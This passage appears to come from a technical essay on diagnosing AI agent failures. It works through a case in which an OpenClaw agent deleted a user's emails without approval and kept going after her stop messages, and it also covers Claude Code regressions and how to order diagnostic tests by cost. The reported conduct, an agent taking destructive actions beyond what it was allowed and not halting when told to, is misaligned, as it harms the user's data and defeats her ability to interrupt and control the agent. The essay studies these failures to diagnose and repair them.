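In this invented case, delivery would be the main fault, but the model would still carry on in 15% of runs after receiving the message (95% interval about 7% to 29%). The priority sentence seems to help, which suggests that the model sometimes put the task ahead of the message. But a difference as large as 6 against 1 would arise by chance about one time in nine, so the operator would need more runs before relying on that sentence.

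Timing complicates the tests. According to OpenClaw's *Command queue*, which describes current versions, a steered message reaches the model only after any running command has finished. One of the agent's commands carried a note about looping until everything old was gone. If that command deleted emails in a loop, even a correctly delivered message could have arrived too late to stop it. The start and end times of each command would show whether this happened. Counting new commands after the message, as well as deleted emails, would distinguish a command that was still running from a model that kept issuing new ones despite the message.

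Little of the evidence for this is public. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) links to a single news report. Yue's posts and screenshots don't include the session transcript or the compaction summary, and neither she nor the press identified the model, the version of OpenClaw or the queue setting. OpenClaw saves its transcripts as ordinary files, so the evidence needed for a diagnosis may have been on her computer when she shut the agent down.

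### Order, cost and overlapping faults

The two cases suggest that before testing memory, perception, instruction following or judgment, the operator should compare what the harness sent to the model with what it was supposed to send. For Claude Code, this means checking the parameters, headers and prompt in each request. For OpenClaw, it means checking the summary and when the user's messages arrived. Such faults tend to occur whenever the conditions are right, so one recorded request can reveal them, whereas the 3% drop could take thousands of runs to detect.

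When several tests remain, a simple rule helps with the order. If a test has probability *p* of finding the fault and costs *c*, the operator should run the tests with the highest *p*/*c* first. Suppose that reading the logs takes half an hour and has a 40% chance of finding the fault, an idle-session test takes two hours and has a 30% chance, and a large evaluation takes 40 hours and would catch the remaining 30%. In that order, the expected time is

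0.5 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 40 = 13.7 hours.

In the reverse order it is 41.6 hours. These numbers are invented, and real probabilities would be rough guesses, but the times often differ so much that the order is clear anyway.

The rule assumes a single fault, so the search ends when a test finds it. In Claude Code, that would have been a mistake, because the deletion bug continued for three days after Anthropic restored the higher effort on April 7. After each repair, the operator should compare the agent with its baseline again and keep looking if a gap remains. The operator should also check that the repair has reached the running agent. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* mentions a user who still found the length limits in the prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal.

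Some repairs take so little effort that they needn't wait for a diagnosis. A longer list of stop phrases is useful whichever explanation of Yue's case is right. The operator should save the old configuration, the transcript and the agent's files before any such repair, because the failure may be impossible to reproduce afterwards.

In Claude Code, the overlapping faults each made the agent worse, so repairing one would have partly improved it. In Yue's case, the faults acted one after the other. The agent began deleting without approval, probably because it had lost her rule, and then her messages failed to stop it. Both faults need repair. Keeping the rule outside the compacted context might have prevented the first failure, but it would not have helped the next user who needed to interrupt a run for another reason. A working stop command alone would have left the lost rule undetected until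 the agent next acted without approval, perhaps when nobody was watching.
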